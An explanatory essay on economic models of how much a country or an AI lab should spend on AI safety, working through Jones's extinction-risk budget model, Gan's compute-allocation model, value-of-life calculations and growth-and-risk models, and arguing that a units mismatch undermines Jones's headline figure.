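# Formal models of how much to spend on AI safety and how to divide compute

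## What an allocation model contains

An allocation model is a set of equations in which one decision-maker divides a limited resource among competing uses and looks for the division with the best result. Economists have long built such models for road safety, health care and pollution. Some economists and AI researchers now build them for AI safety, meaning work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm. The harms they have in mind are extreme. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a one-time event that kills everyone. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a permanent loss of human control over AI. (Charles Jones is a growth economist at Stanford, now on leave at the AI company Anthropic; he wrote his papers on the subject before that move, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics.)

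Allocation can mean three things here. The first is how much of a country's income should go to reducing the risk from AI, where the safety share is a fraction of income. The second is how a single AI company, or lab, should split its compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) among paying customers, building stronger models and safety research. In that case, the safety share is a fraction of the lab's compute. The third is who gets access to compute at all. *what research commons can learn from ubi*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a universal basic income, which is a cash floor for everyone, with a pool of free compute, datasets and models for AI safety researchers only. A model of access has to track separate people, while models of national spending and of a lab's compute mostly need only one average person or one lab.

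### The planner and the other parts

Every such model has a planner, a single imagined decision-maker who chooses the allocation. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) describes the planner as a real or fictitious entity that represents what a society prefers. Nobody runs a country this way, but assuming a planner lets a modeller work out the best allocation before considering whether anyone would choose it.

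The planner ranks outcomes with a welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's consumption and survival into one number. Rosenfeld and Xu write it as a weighted average of individual utilities, where utility measures how well off a person is and the planner picks the weights. They point out that equal weighting is itself a judgement about whose gains matter. A planner could instead favour the poor, or guarantee everyone a minimum. The planner must also choose how population size affects welfare. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a planner who adds up utility, so that more people means more welfare, with one who cares only about the average, and allows for every position in between.

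The limited resource is income or compute. The choice variable is what the planner sets, usually the safety share. The last part is an assumed link from spending to risk, and it is the least well supported. Modellers typically assume that risk falls as spending rises, with each extra dollar removing less risk than the last. The steepness of that curve is close to guesswork. Jones tries a very wide range of values for the effectiveness of spending. Gan starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent under a safety-case regime, where developers must make the case that a system is safe before going ahead. To estimate the productivity of safety research, Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, which is Gan's own modelling choice.

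### Putting money and survival in one unit

A planner who trades consumption against survival needs a common unit for the two. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in this group is the total they would pay, $10 million.

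The value of a life can also be used to calculate what a reduction in risk is worth. At $10 million per life, cutting each person's risk of death by one in 10,000 is worth $1,000 per person, or $340 billion for a country of 340 million people.

The value of a statistical life is not the price at which anyone would agree to die. The EPA has considered calling it the "value of mortality risk reduction" because the usual name suggests a price tag on a particular person. The estimates come partly from surveys and partly from behaviour, such as the extra pay for dangerous jobs or what drivers pay for safer cars. They vary a fair amount. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Jones uses $10 million. Platypus Economics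 estimates that airbags in American cars cost about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life, which is far below the official figures.

Official practice is not entirely settled, though. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* reports that in a January 2026 rule on turbine emissions, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on avoided health harms while it considers other methods, because it said its old approach conveyed more certainty than it should have.

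The size of the risks is a more serious worry for AI models. EPA regulations typically cut a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. Jones multiplies the same $10 million by a 1 percent risk and gets $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). People who would happily pay $100 to avoid a tiny risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid one a thousand times larger. Simple multiplication therefore works for small risks, such as those that airbags reduce, but becomes less reliable as the amount approaches a person's whole income.

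### When to stop spending

Suppose a country of 340 million people can spend on safety in steps of $100 billion, with each step removing less risk than the last. The risk figures in this table are invented.

| Step ($100 billion each) | Cut in each person's risk of death | Expected deaths avoided | Value at $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 in a million | 34,000 | $340 billion |
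| Second | 50 in a million | 17,000 | $170 billion |
| Third | 30 in a million | 10,200 | $102 billion |
| Fourth | 15 in a million | 5,100 | $51 billion |

The planner should buy three steps. The third yields $102 billion worth of safety for $100 billion of lost consumption, which is about even, and the fourth yields only $51 billion. The general rule is that, at an optimum, the last unit of the resource is worth the same in every use. If the last dollar did more good in safety than in consumption, moving another dollar to safety would raise welfare. In Jones's spending model, the value of the last dollar of consumption therefore equals the fall in extinction risk that a dollar buys, times the value of the life that lies ahead.

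Checking whether total benefits exceed total costs, which the EPA calls a benefit-cost test, gives a worse answer. All four steps together cost $400 billion and yield $663 billion, so the package passes, but the country would be $49 billion better off without the fourth step.

The rule also applies to compute and across time. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) study decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning. They show that on the best path, moving a small unit of consumption from one date to another leaves total welfare unchanged, after adjusting for what the unit would have earned in between and for the lower weight on later welfare. They add that the adjusted values at the two dates can differ where a hard limit binds, such as a subsistence minimum, because the planner can't make the move that would equalize them.

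### Curvature

In the table every forgone dollar hurts equally. That is a reasonable shortcut for small sums and a bad one for a tenth of national income. Modellers handle this with a utility formula:

u(c) = c^(1−θ) / (1−θ)

Here c is consumption and θ is the curvature, which sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. One more dollar adds c^(−θ) to utility. If income doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much as before when θ = 1, and a quarter as much when θ = 2. (At exactly θ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the logarithm of c takes its place.)

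| Income (today = 1) | Utility at θ = 1 | Utility at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.39 | −0.25 |
| 8 | 2.08 | −0.125 |

At θ = 1, every doubling of income adds 0.69 to utility, which has no upper limit. At θ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5 and the next 0.25, and utility stays below zero however rich people become. Negative utilities don't affect comparisons between incomes, but they become a problem once the model includes death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) sets the utility of being dead at zero, so he has to add a constant to the formula to make life worth having. He chooses the constant so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, roughly the figure for the United States.

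With that constant and θ = 2, utility is 6 today, 6.5 after income doubles, and always below 7. A planner offered a single gamble between extinction and unlimited wealth should therefore accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of extinction. At θ = 1, utility has no upper limit, so the same planner should accept almost any risk short of certainty if the increase in wealth is large enough. Both values of θ are common in economics, so a headline result can depend heavily on a parameter that most of its readers will never see.

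### Discounting, hazard and the planning horizon

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a modeller lowers the weight of later welfare. Jones's spending model has a rate of about 1 percent, so welfare fifty years from now counts 61 percent as much as welfare today. Growiec and Prettner report that macroeconomic models usually have rates around 5 percent, which would lower that figure to about 8 percent.

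Tannira and Bettencourt trace discounting to three sources: people may be impatient, they may not be there to receive a later benefit, or the baseline against which the benefit is measured may grow, as when an economy expands and a given sum counts for less. Extinction risk belongs to the second source. Growiec and Prettner show that with a constant population and no other reason to discount, the discount rate equals the yearly risk of extinction. A modeller who already multiplies future welfare by the chance of survival should therefore not add the same risk to the discount rate, because that would count it twice.

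That yearly risk is an example of a hazard: the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, but the resulting probabilities do not. If H is the sum of the hazards over a period, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

One case in *The A.I. Dilemma* has a hazard of 1 percent a year for 40 years, which gives a cumulative hazard H of 0.4 and a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. The gap between H and the probability widens as risk rises. Gan works from a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months, which means H is about 1.39. Safety research that halved the hazard throughout would lower the chance by a third, to 50 percent, rather than by half, to 37.5 percent.

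The planning horizon is the period over which the modeller counts costs and benefits. In Jones's spending model, the risk strikes once, after ten years in the baseline, and the benefit is the remaining lifetime of people already alive. Gan counts the services that customers lose over 60 months. Gan's discount rate of 3 percent a year reduces the final month's weight by only about 14 percent, so it can't matter much. Over a century, the same rate would reduce it by about 95 percent.

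### Maximising welfare or minimising risk

Jones's planner chooses the amount of safety spending that maximises welfare. Gan's regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe within limits set in advance. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the risky period, and no advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

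The two exercises can produce similar numbers that mean different things. Jones's baseline safety share is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, the point at which another dollar of safety stops being worth its cost. Gan finds that customers can fund a constant safety share of 14.8 percent of a lab's compute, which is the most that the permitted sacrifice allows. A larger permitted sacrifice would give a larger share, but the calculation does not show whether it would be worth it.

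A modeller who minimises risk within a budget doesn't have to put a price on a life, but the size of the budget implies one. In the invented example above, a regulator with $200 billion buys two steps but not the third, which would have avoided deaths at about $9.8 million each. Whoever set the budget has in effect valued a statistical life at less than that. A $400 billion budget would pay for a step that costs $19.6 million per death avoided. Fixing a budget may still be more practical, since a legislature can vote for one without agreeing on θ or on how much to value future generations.

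Three assumptions need checking in all of these models. The first is that institutions stay fixed and do as they are told. Gan, for example, assumes a single lab that has no aims of its own and whose uses of compute a regulator can see and control. The second is the planning horizon, since costs and benefits outside it are ignored. The third concerns basic needs, because a planner who maximises a plain sum or average can leave some people below any basic-needs floor (a minimum of consumption or access that must be met first) if others gain enough.

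## One-period calculations of a national safety budget

Jones uses Covid-19 as a benchmark. The disease killed 1.3 million people in the United States, which he treats as a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade. Jones argues that if sacrificing that much GDP made sense for Covid-19, a similar sacrifice might make sense for AI.

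Jones admits that the comparison is loose. Nobody picked 4 percent as the right amount. Hall, Jones and Klenow calculated in 2020, from an early mortality estimate of 0.44 percent, that Americans would have given up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic. The 0.3 percent also counts people who died despite the precautions, not the deaths that the precautions prevented. And the pandemic was short. Spending 4 percent of one year's GDP against a 0.3 percent risk is proportional to spending about 13 percent of one year's GDP against a 1 percent risk. Spread over ten years, that is 1.3 percent a year, far below the 15.8 percent that Jones gets from his model. The difference comes from a mismatch of units in his calculation.

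### Earlier estimates

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, had already put a price on extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, sets out the sum: six billion deaths, doubled to allow for people who would never be born, at $50,000 each, or $600 trillion. The $50,000 is so low because Posner cuts the value of a life a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, a step for which Parson finds no persuasive argument. Posner then considers a particle accelerator with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of destroying the Earth. Over ten years the expected loss is about $500 million, enough to turn a project with net benefits of $400 million into one that loses $100 million. (He set superintelligent machines aside, as a danger that would need decades of further science.)

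Posner judges whether a society spends enough on a risk by dividing its actual spending by the size of the loss. The result is an implied probability of disaster, and if it is much lower than the best estimate of the actual probability, the society should spend more. Parson points out that this ignores how much the spending reduces the risk. Suppose that 1 percent more spending lowers the probability of disaster by *a* percent. The best budget is then *a* times the probability times the loss. If spending can't lower the probability, the best budget is zero, however large the loss. Jones's formula has the same three factors.

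Posner's doubling gives unborn people some weight. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, goes much further and argues that preventing even very unlikely events could be worth a great deal because it protects the value of all future human lives. That argument persuades only people who accept that the absence of future generations would be a huge loss. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, add that a government that funded everything this argument justifies would spend more than most voters would accept, and they try to avoid relying on it.

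They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give a risk of at least 17 percent per century, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of fewer than 9 billion. Each American therefore faces roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in one over the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

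Shulman and Thornley then estimate that a package of measures, including vaccines, pathogen monitoring, arms control and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume that it cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent for ten years. About 80 percent of the life-years saved belong to Americans already alive. Counting only those Americans, the benefit is about $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs. With the figures they consider more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefit exceeds $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

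The case for spending more to prevent catastrophes in general therefore doesn't depend on counting benefits to future generations, but the calculation establishes much less about AI in particular. At most $10 billion of the package goes to AI safety and governance, about $1 billion a year, and Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the effect of that part separately. The figure of 0.1 percentage points is their judgement about the whole package. They think the measures would save at least one of a thousand worlds that fit the evidence as well as ours does. And because they compare total benefits with total costs, they can't find the point at which a government should stop increasing its spending.

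### Jones's model

Jones looks for that point. In his model an average person lives through one period of T years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The person has income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The best x maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β is the discount for the wait. Jones calls the calculation selfish because V covers only the person's own remaining years. Income does not depend on x, so AI arrives and makes people richer whatever they spend on safety.

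The risk function is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 e^(−αNx)

The risk is δ0 with no safety spending. Spending can remove only a fraction φ of it, so (1 − φ)δ0 remains however much the country spends. N is the number of people who each pay x, and α is the effectiveness of their combined spending. The exponential means that spending has diminishing returns. If one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, a second year's GDP removes half of the removable risk that is left.

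Few people have any intuition about α, so Jones starts from a quantity that is easier to estimate, the fraction ξ of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on safety. A year's GDP is 1/T of the income of the whole period, so αN = −T ln(1 − ξ).

The rule that the last dollar must be worth as much in safety as in consumption becomes

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

Here u′(c) is the value of the last dollar of consumption and −δ′(x) is the risk that the last dollar of safety removes. Multiplying both sides by x and rearranging gives the version that Jones finds most useful:

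s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c)

Here s is the safety share, and the elasticity η is the percentage fall in risk from 1 percent more safety spending. The last factor is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the elasticity times the risk times the value of remaining life.

Jones first tries deliberately low guesses: 0.01 for effectiveness (the elasticity η), 1 percent for the risk and 180 for the value of life ($10 million divided by American consumption of $56,000 per person). Their product is 1.8 percent. An elasticity ten times higher and a risk ten times lower would give the same answer. The formula can help set the size of a budget, but it can't show whether a country should have one, because η is zero when there is no spending and s = 0 therefore always satisfies the equation.

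### The baseline by hand

In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, and half of it is removable (φ = 0.5). Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part (ξ = 0.5). The period is ten years, and curvature θ is 2. A typical 40-year-old with 40 years left has a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. If the disaster happens ten years later, 30 of the 40 years are left, so the value falls to 135. Discounting at about 1 percent a year reduces it to 122.

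With income set at 1, x is also the safety share. The exponent is −10 × ln 0.5 = 6.93. A little more x lowers the extinction risk at the rate 6.93 × 0.005 × e^(−6.93x), and with θ = 2 the last unit of consumption is worth 1/(1 − x)². The optimum is therefore where

1/(1 − x)² = 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × e^(−6.93x)

or, after rearranging,

e^(6.93x) = 4.23(1 − x)²

The left side rises with x and the right side falls, so they cross only once. A few trial values locate the crossing.

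| Safety share x | e^(6.93x) | 4.23(1 − x)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.23 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 3.43 |
| 15.8% | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 4.00 | 2.71 |

Spending 15.8 percent removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Multiplying the formula's three factors (an elasticity of 0.275, a risk of 0.67 percent, and a remaining life now worth 103 years of consumption) gives about 0.19, which matches the ratio of spending to what is left, 0.158/0.842.

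### Other parameter values

Jones changes one parameter at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Safety share of GDP per year | Extinction risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| One-fifth of the risk removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Four-fifths of the risk removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
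| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Value of a statistical life $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Value of a statistical life $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Risk strikes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Risk strikes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The share spent on safety falls if that spending becomes either less or more effective. The planner stops spending early if the money achieves little, and needs less money to do the job if each dollar achieves a lot.

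A longer horizon leaves fewer years of life to protect and gives the country more years in which to pay. Remaining life is worth about 150 years of consumption after 5 years, 122 after 10 and 74 after 20. As the horizon lengthens from 5 to 20 years, the share of GDP spent each year falls from 16.9 to 10.2 percent, but total spending rises from about 0.85 to 2 years' worth of GDP.

In the last row, Jones adds one future generation as large as the present one and values a newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old. He describes this as tripling the value at stake, but tripling would give 27.4 percent rather than the published 29.5 percent. The published figure fits a calculation in which people alive today use up ten years of their remaining life before the risk strikes and newborns use up none, which multiplies the value at stake by 3.67.

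### When the best budget is zero

A country should spend nothing if even the first dollar of safety is worth less than the consumption it displaces. At x = 0 a unit of consumption is worth 1, and a unit of safety spending is worth αNφδ0βV. The best budget is therefore zero when

αN × φδ0βV ≤ 1

Jones simplifies the condition for a zero budget. The product φδ0βV is people's willingness to pay to eliminate the removable risk, measured in years of income. It equals half of 1 percent of 122, or about 0.6. For small ξ, αN is close to ξT, so the condition becomes ξT × (willingness to pay) < 1. At the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, or 4.23 without the approximation. The best budget would be zero if ξ or φ were one-fifth as large, or if the initial risk were below about 0.24 percent.

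Such cases are common in Jones's simulations. He draws 10 million sets of parameters, with the initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent, the removable fraction from 0 to 100 percent, ξ from 0 to 99 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the horizon from 5 to 20 years. The average safety share is 8.1 percent of GDP. It is zero in 33.1 percent of the draws and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent. Counting one future generation raises the average to 18.4 percent, and allowing an initial risk of up to 10 percent raises it to 20.7 percent. (An average of many best budgets isn't necessarily the best budget for a planner who doesn't know which draw is true.)

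These figures have reached policy debate. The Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) puts the baseline result at above 8 percent, but that figure is the simulation average. The mistake is easy to make because Jones's conclusion pairs "more than 8%" with the baseline's assumptions about effectiveness.

### A mismatch of units

The baseline result of 15.8 percent can't be the optimum, because the country would do better to spend nothing. Someone who pays 15.8 percent of income for ten years gives up 1.58 years' income. In return, the risk of extinction falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 years' income if a life is worth 122 years' income. With GDP at $85,000 per person, the country pays about $134,000 per person, or $40 million for each expected death it avoids, while valuing a life at $10 million.

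Jones's equation uses inconsistent units for its ten-year period. He measures safety spending in units of ten years' income, so a year's GDP is x = 0.1, but he measures the value of life in single years of consumption. In the equation, a unit of x therefore costs one year's consumption but buys ten years' worth of safety. Measuring life in ten-year units as well divides 122 by ten and reduces 4.23 to 0.42, so the equation no longer has a positive solution. At Jones's baseline, the first dollar of safety spending then buys 42 cents' worth of protection, and the best budget is zero.

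Jones makes the same slip in a shortcut he offers for intuition. He takes a willingness to pay of 60 percent, subtracts 20 percent for limited effectiveness and gets a safety share of about 40 percent. But the 60 percent is a share of one year's income, paid once, while the 40 percent is paid every year for ten years. Spread over the decade, the willingness to pay is 6 percent a year, which is less than the 20 percent adjustment.

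An independent check comes from information security, where Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best budget never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss it protects against. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this ceiling to spending on controls for AI agents. The ceiling also holds for Jones's risk function. The removable loss in his baseline is 0.6 years' income, so the best budget is at most about 0.22 years' income, or 2.2 percent of GDP a year for ten years, whatever the value of ξ.

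With matching units, the best budget is zero in every row of Jones's table except the last. A longer horizon now only lowers the value of spending. The first dollar buys 52 cents' worth of protection if the risk strikes after 5 years and 26 cents' worth if it strikes after 20, because older people have less life left to protect. Over the ranges in Jones's simulations, more than four-fifths of the draws would give a budget of zero. His own parameters therefore do not support his claim that a selfish country should spend at least 1 percent of GDP in most scenarios.

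A large safety budget is still justified under stronger assumptions. With everything else at the baseline, some spending is worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, or once a year's GDP would eliminate more than about 81 percent of the removable risk. At a 5 percent risk, which is around the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers, the best safety share is 8.3 percent of GDP. For a ten-year period the correction divides the risk by ten, so this is the share Jones published for a risk of 0.5 percent. At a 1 percent risk, the best share is about 4.9 percent if one future generation is counted. With the units corrected, whether a country should spend anything at that risk can depend on whether future generations count, whereas Jones presents them as an optional extra that only strengthens his conclusion.

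All these results come from the March 2025 working paper, and Jones repeated them in slides that August. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), keeps the main figures: $100,000 per person to avoid a 1 percent risk, perhaps 5 percent of GDP a year over two decades, and at least 1 percent of GDP in most scenarios. The main change is that it places the danger in "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. The first two figures do not depend on the model. They are what people would pay to remove the whole risk, so they are an upper limit on a sensible budget.

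### Extinction and the sum of individual deaths

Jones measures the cost of extinction by adding up what every living person would pay to stay alive. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of his paper, calls its core conclusion "incontrovertible" but questions this step. She cites the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö as a precedent for adding lives up in this way, and also for the point that philosophers don't all agree that extinction is bad. Her own doubt is that people may be less willing to pay to prevent extinction than to prevent the same number of separate deaths. The small sums that the United States has spent on asteroid defence are consistent with this, but also with her other explanation, that the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge, and with each country hoping that another will pay.

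Jones has a good reply, which is that nobody in his model needs to care about extinction as such. A driver who would pay to avoid a small chance of dying in a crash has the same reason to pay to avoid a small chance of dying from AI, and the sum of lives is the total that all these people would pay. The weak point is the $10 million figure, which comes from deaths that leave other people behind. Part of what people pay for may be to spare their families. In an extinction nobody is left to grieve, but the families die too, so it is hard to say whether the right figure would be higher or lower.

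The larger gap in these calculations is that they leave out people who don't exist yet. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of no catastrophe, one that kills 99 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. If only the present generation counts, the first 99 percent of deaths are a much larger loss than the last 1 percent. Parfit argued that the last 1 percent is worse if all generations count equally, because it rules out everyone who would have come later. For anyone who thinks those later lives would be good and gives them some weight, counting only present deaths understates the loss from extinction.

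Some catastrophes involve no deaths. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises mass unemployment and the concentration of economic and political power in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides dated 2023 although they discuss the 2025 paper. The value of a statistical life can't be used to measure these losses, so a planner who wanted to include them would need another measure.

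### Safety spending and the pace of AI

Lashkari also doubts that a country can choose its safety spending separately from how fast it develops AI, because most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk affect AI development. When a developer holds back a model for six months of testing, the lost output may cost more than the testers' salaries. Jones's equation leaves out this loss because income in it does not depend on x. Jones's own list of possible strategies begins with slowing down, which a country does not buy out of a fixed income.

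Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* makes the opposite simplification, in which the planner chooses how far to develop AI but cannot buy safety. Lashkari sets up, but does not solve, a combined problem in which the planner chooses both development and safety spending and learns more about the danger over time. Slowing down would add to what people give up for safety, since they would wait longer for higher incomes and perhaps for cures, but it could also lower the risk directly. The best safety budget could therefore rise or fall.

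Jones's assumption is reasonable for research that does not delay anything, such as finding ways to inspect the inside of a model, but less reasonable at the scale of his results. Lashkari puts total AI investment at about 1 percent of American GDP at the time of his talk, so a safety share of 15.8 percent would have been about sixteen times that amount. A programme of that size would probably compete with AI companies for researchers and chips, and so would affect the pace of development whether or not anyone intended it.

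The one-period set-up also rules out learning, because the country picks a safety share at the start and keeps to it for ten years. A real government could spend a little, see whether the research works and then decide on the rest. That option would make a small early budget more attractive than Jones's condition for spending nothing suggests, because the money would also buy information.

### What the money achieves

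*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work like Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence (a system far more capable than people and with different aims) would harm people, without considering its incentives to harm or help them. In Jones's model, an argument of this kind would lower δ0. This could change the budget greatly, because a 5 percent risk justifies a large budget and a 2 percent risk justifies none.

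Effectiveness is even less certain, and Jones doesn't try to estimate it. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* very roughly estimates the cost of lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.01 percent at between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year, based partly on plans for asteroid defence, a much better understood technology. At $10 million per life, a reduction of that size is worth $340 billion to the United States, which is about 300 times the lowest cost estimate and about a tenth of the highest.

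The risk function also does not allow safety spending to increase risk. In practice, a large safety budget could train people who go on to build stronger models, or pay for methods that make dangerous systems easier to sell. To account for these effects, a planner would need a function in which risk can rise with spending.

The shape of the curve matters most for budgets of a realistic size. Jones says in his slides that it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, and Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, cites the same figure in describing how economists received the paper. With 340 million lives valued at $10 million each, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 34,000. On Jones's baseline curve, it lowers the chance by only about 1 in 83,000.

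But that curve is based on an estimate of what spending a whole year's GDP, some $29 trillion, would achieve. The same estimate implies that the first $100 billion would remove 0.24 percent of the removable risk. The first $100 billion might do much better than that, because the most promising ideas would be funded first. If the curve starts steeply and flattens early, $100 billion could be well worth spending even if 15.8 percent of GDP is not. To break even, the $100 billion would have to remove about 0.6 percent of the removable risk.

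## Welfare models with long horizons

One-period models hold income and danger fixed while the planner chooses a budget, but both change over several decades. Growth can create new dangers, but it also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more for safety. Long-horizon models track these changes year by year. Economists use them to work out whether a growing society eventually becomes safe, and how much risk of extinction it should accept in exchange for faster growth.

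### Why richer societies buy more safety

An extra dollar matters less to richer people, but an extra year of life matters at least as much. *The A.I. Dilemma* values a year of life at six times a year's consumption today. This multiple therefore rises as consumption grows, and the curvature θ determines how fast.

| Income (today = 1) | Value of a year of life in years of consumption, θ = 1 | Same, θ = 2 |
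|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 13 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 27 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 55 |

When θ = 2, the multiple more than doubles each time income doubles, so it is worth spending a larger share of income on survival as income grows. When θ = 1, the multiple rises slowly with income.

Jones built a growth model around this effect in 2016. As Clancy (2024) explains in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, inventors in the model choose between conventional technology and technology that saves lives. As a society gets richer, it "pivots to safety", accepting slower growth in exchange for a better chance of survival, and the pivot is larger when θ is higher. In the fuller version of the model, growth does no harm, but growth and safety draw on the same pool of inventors.

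Clancy lists several trends that fit. Health accounts for a growing share of research and of total spending, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. These are only correlations, and they mostly concern protection that people can buy for themselves or their neighbours, whereas individuals can't buy their own protection from extinction.

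### When growth itself is dangerous

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, applied the idea to catastrophes that growth helps to cause. In Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft the yearly hazard is

hazard = k × C^ε / H^β

Here C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods (anything from pollution controls to better locks on nuclear weapons), and k is a constant. One percent more consumption raises the hazard by about ε percent, and one percent more safety output lowers it by about β percent. The formula uses totals rather than amounts per person because some risks depend on totals, as climate change does on total emissions.

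The planner divides workers and scientists between the two sectors. If both sectors grow at the same rate, the hazard rises whenever ε is larger than β. Aschenbrenner simulates an economy with ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, in which doubling both consumption and safety raises the hazard by 7 percent.

| | Fixed share of effort for safety | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Hazard falls towards zero | Hazard falls towards zero |
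| ε moderately above β | Hazard grows without limit | Hazard falls towards zero if θ is above 1; otherwise catastrophe is eventually certain |
| ε far above β | Hazard grows without limit | Catastrophe is eventually certain |

The threshold for "far above" depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. The estimates Aschenbrenner cites put it between 1.5 and 3 times β. He thinks the middle row is the most likely, because the danger has grown over the past century even though efforts to reduce it have grown from almost nothing. But he found no good data on safety spending, and he considers the last row "surprisingly possible".

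In the middle row with θ above 1, the hazard rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, a term they also use for pollution that follows the same path as countries develop. The simulation starts today with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and 95 percent of workers producing consumption goods. The hazard keeps rising for a while, even as workers and later scientists move into safety, and then declines towards zero. The planner discounts the future at 2 percent a year, so the result does not depend on special concern for distant generations.

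The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the model's link between consumption and danger. According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper on the subject, he argues that the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology, and that without the link the model gives little reason to expect those risks to fall. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that fear of rivals can lead a country to build dangerous technology no matter how rich it is.

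### Time spent in danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) answer the first objection in *Existential Risk and Growth* by letting technology raise the hazard directly. They have since revised the paper, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a version from January 2026.

The first model has no safety policy. Its risk is state risk, meaning that each level of technology has its own annual hazard and the total danger depends on how long the world stays at each level. Suppose the world must pass through three stages of 50 years each, with hazards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 percent a year, and is safe afterwards. The hazards add up to 0.2, so the chance of survival is 82 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years, the hazards add up to 0.1 and the chance of survival is 90 percent. Faster progress raises the risk in the near term, because the world reaches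 the more dangerous second stage sooner, but it lowers the total risk.

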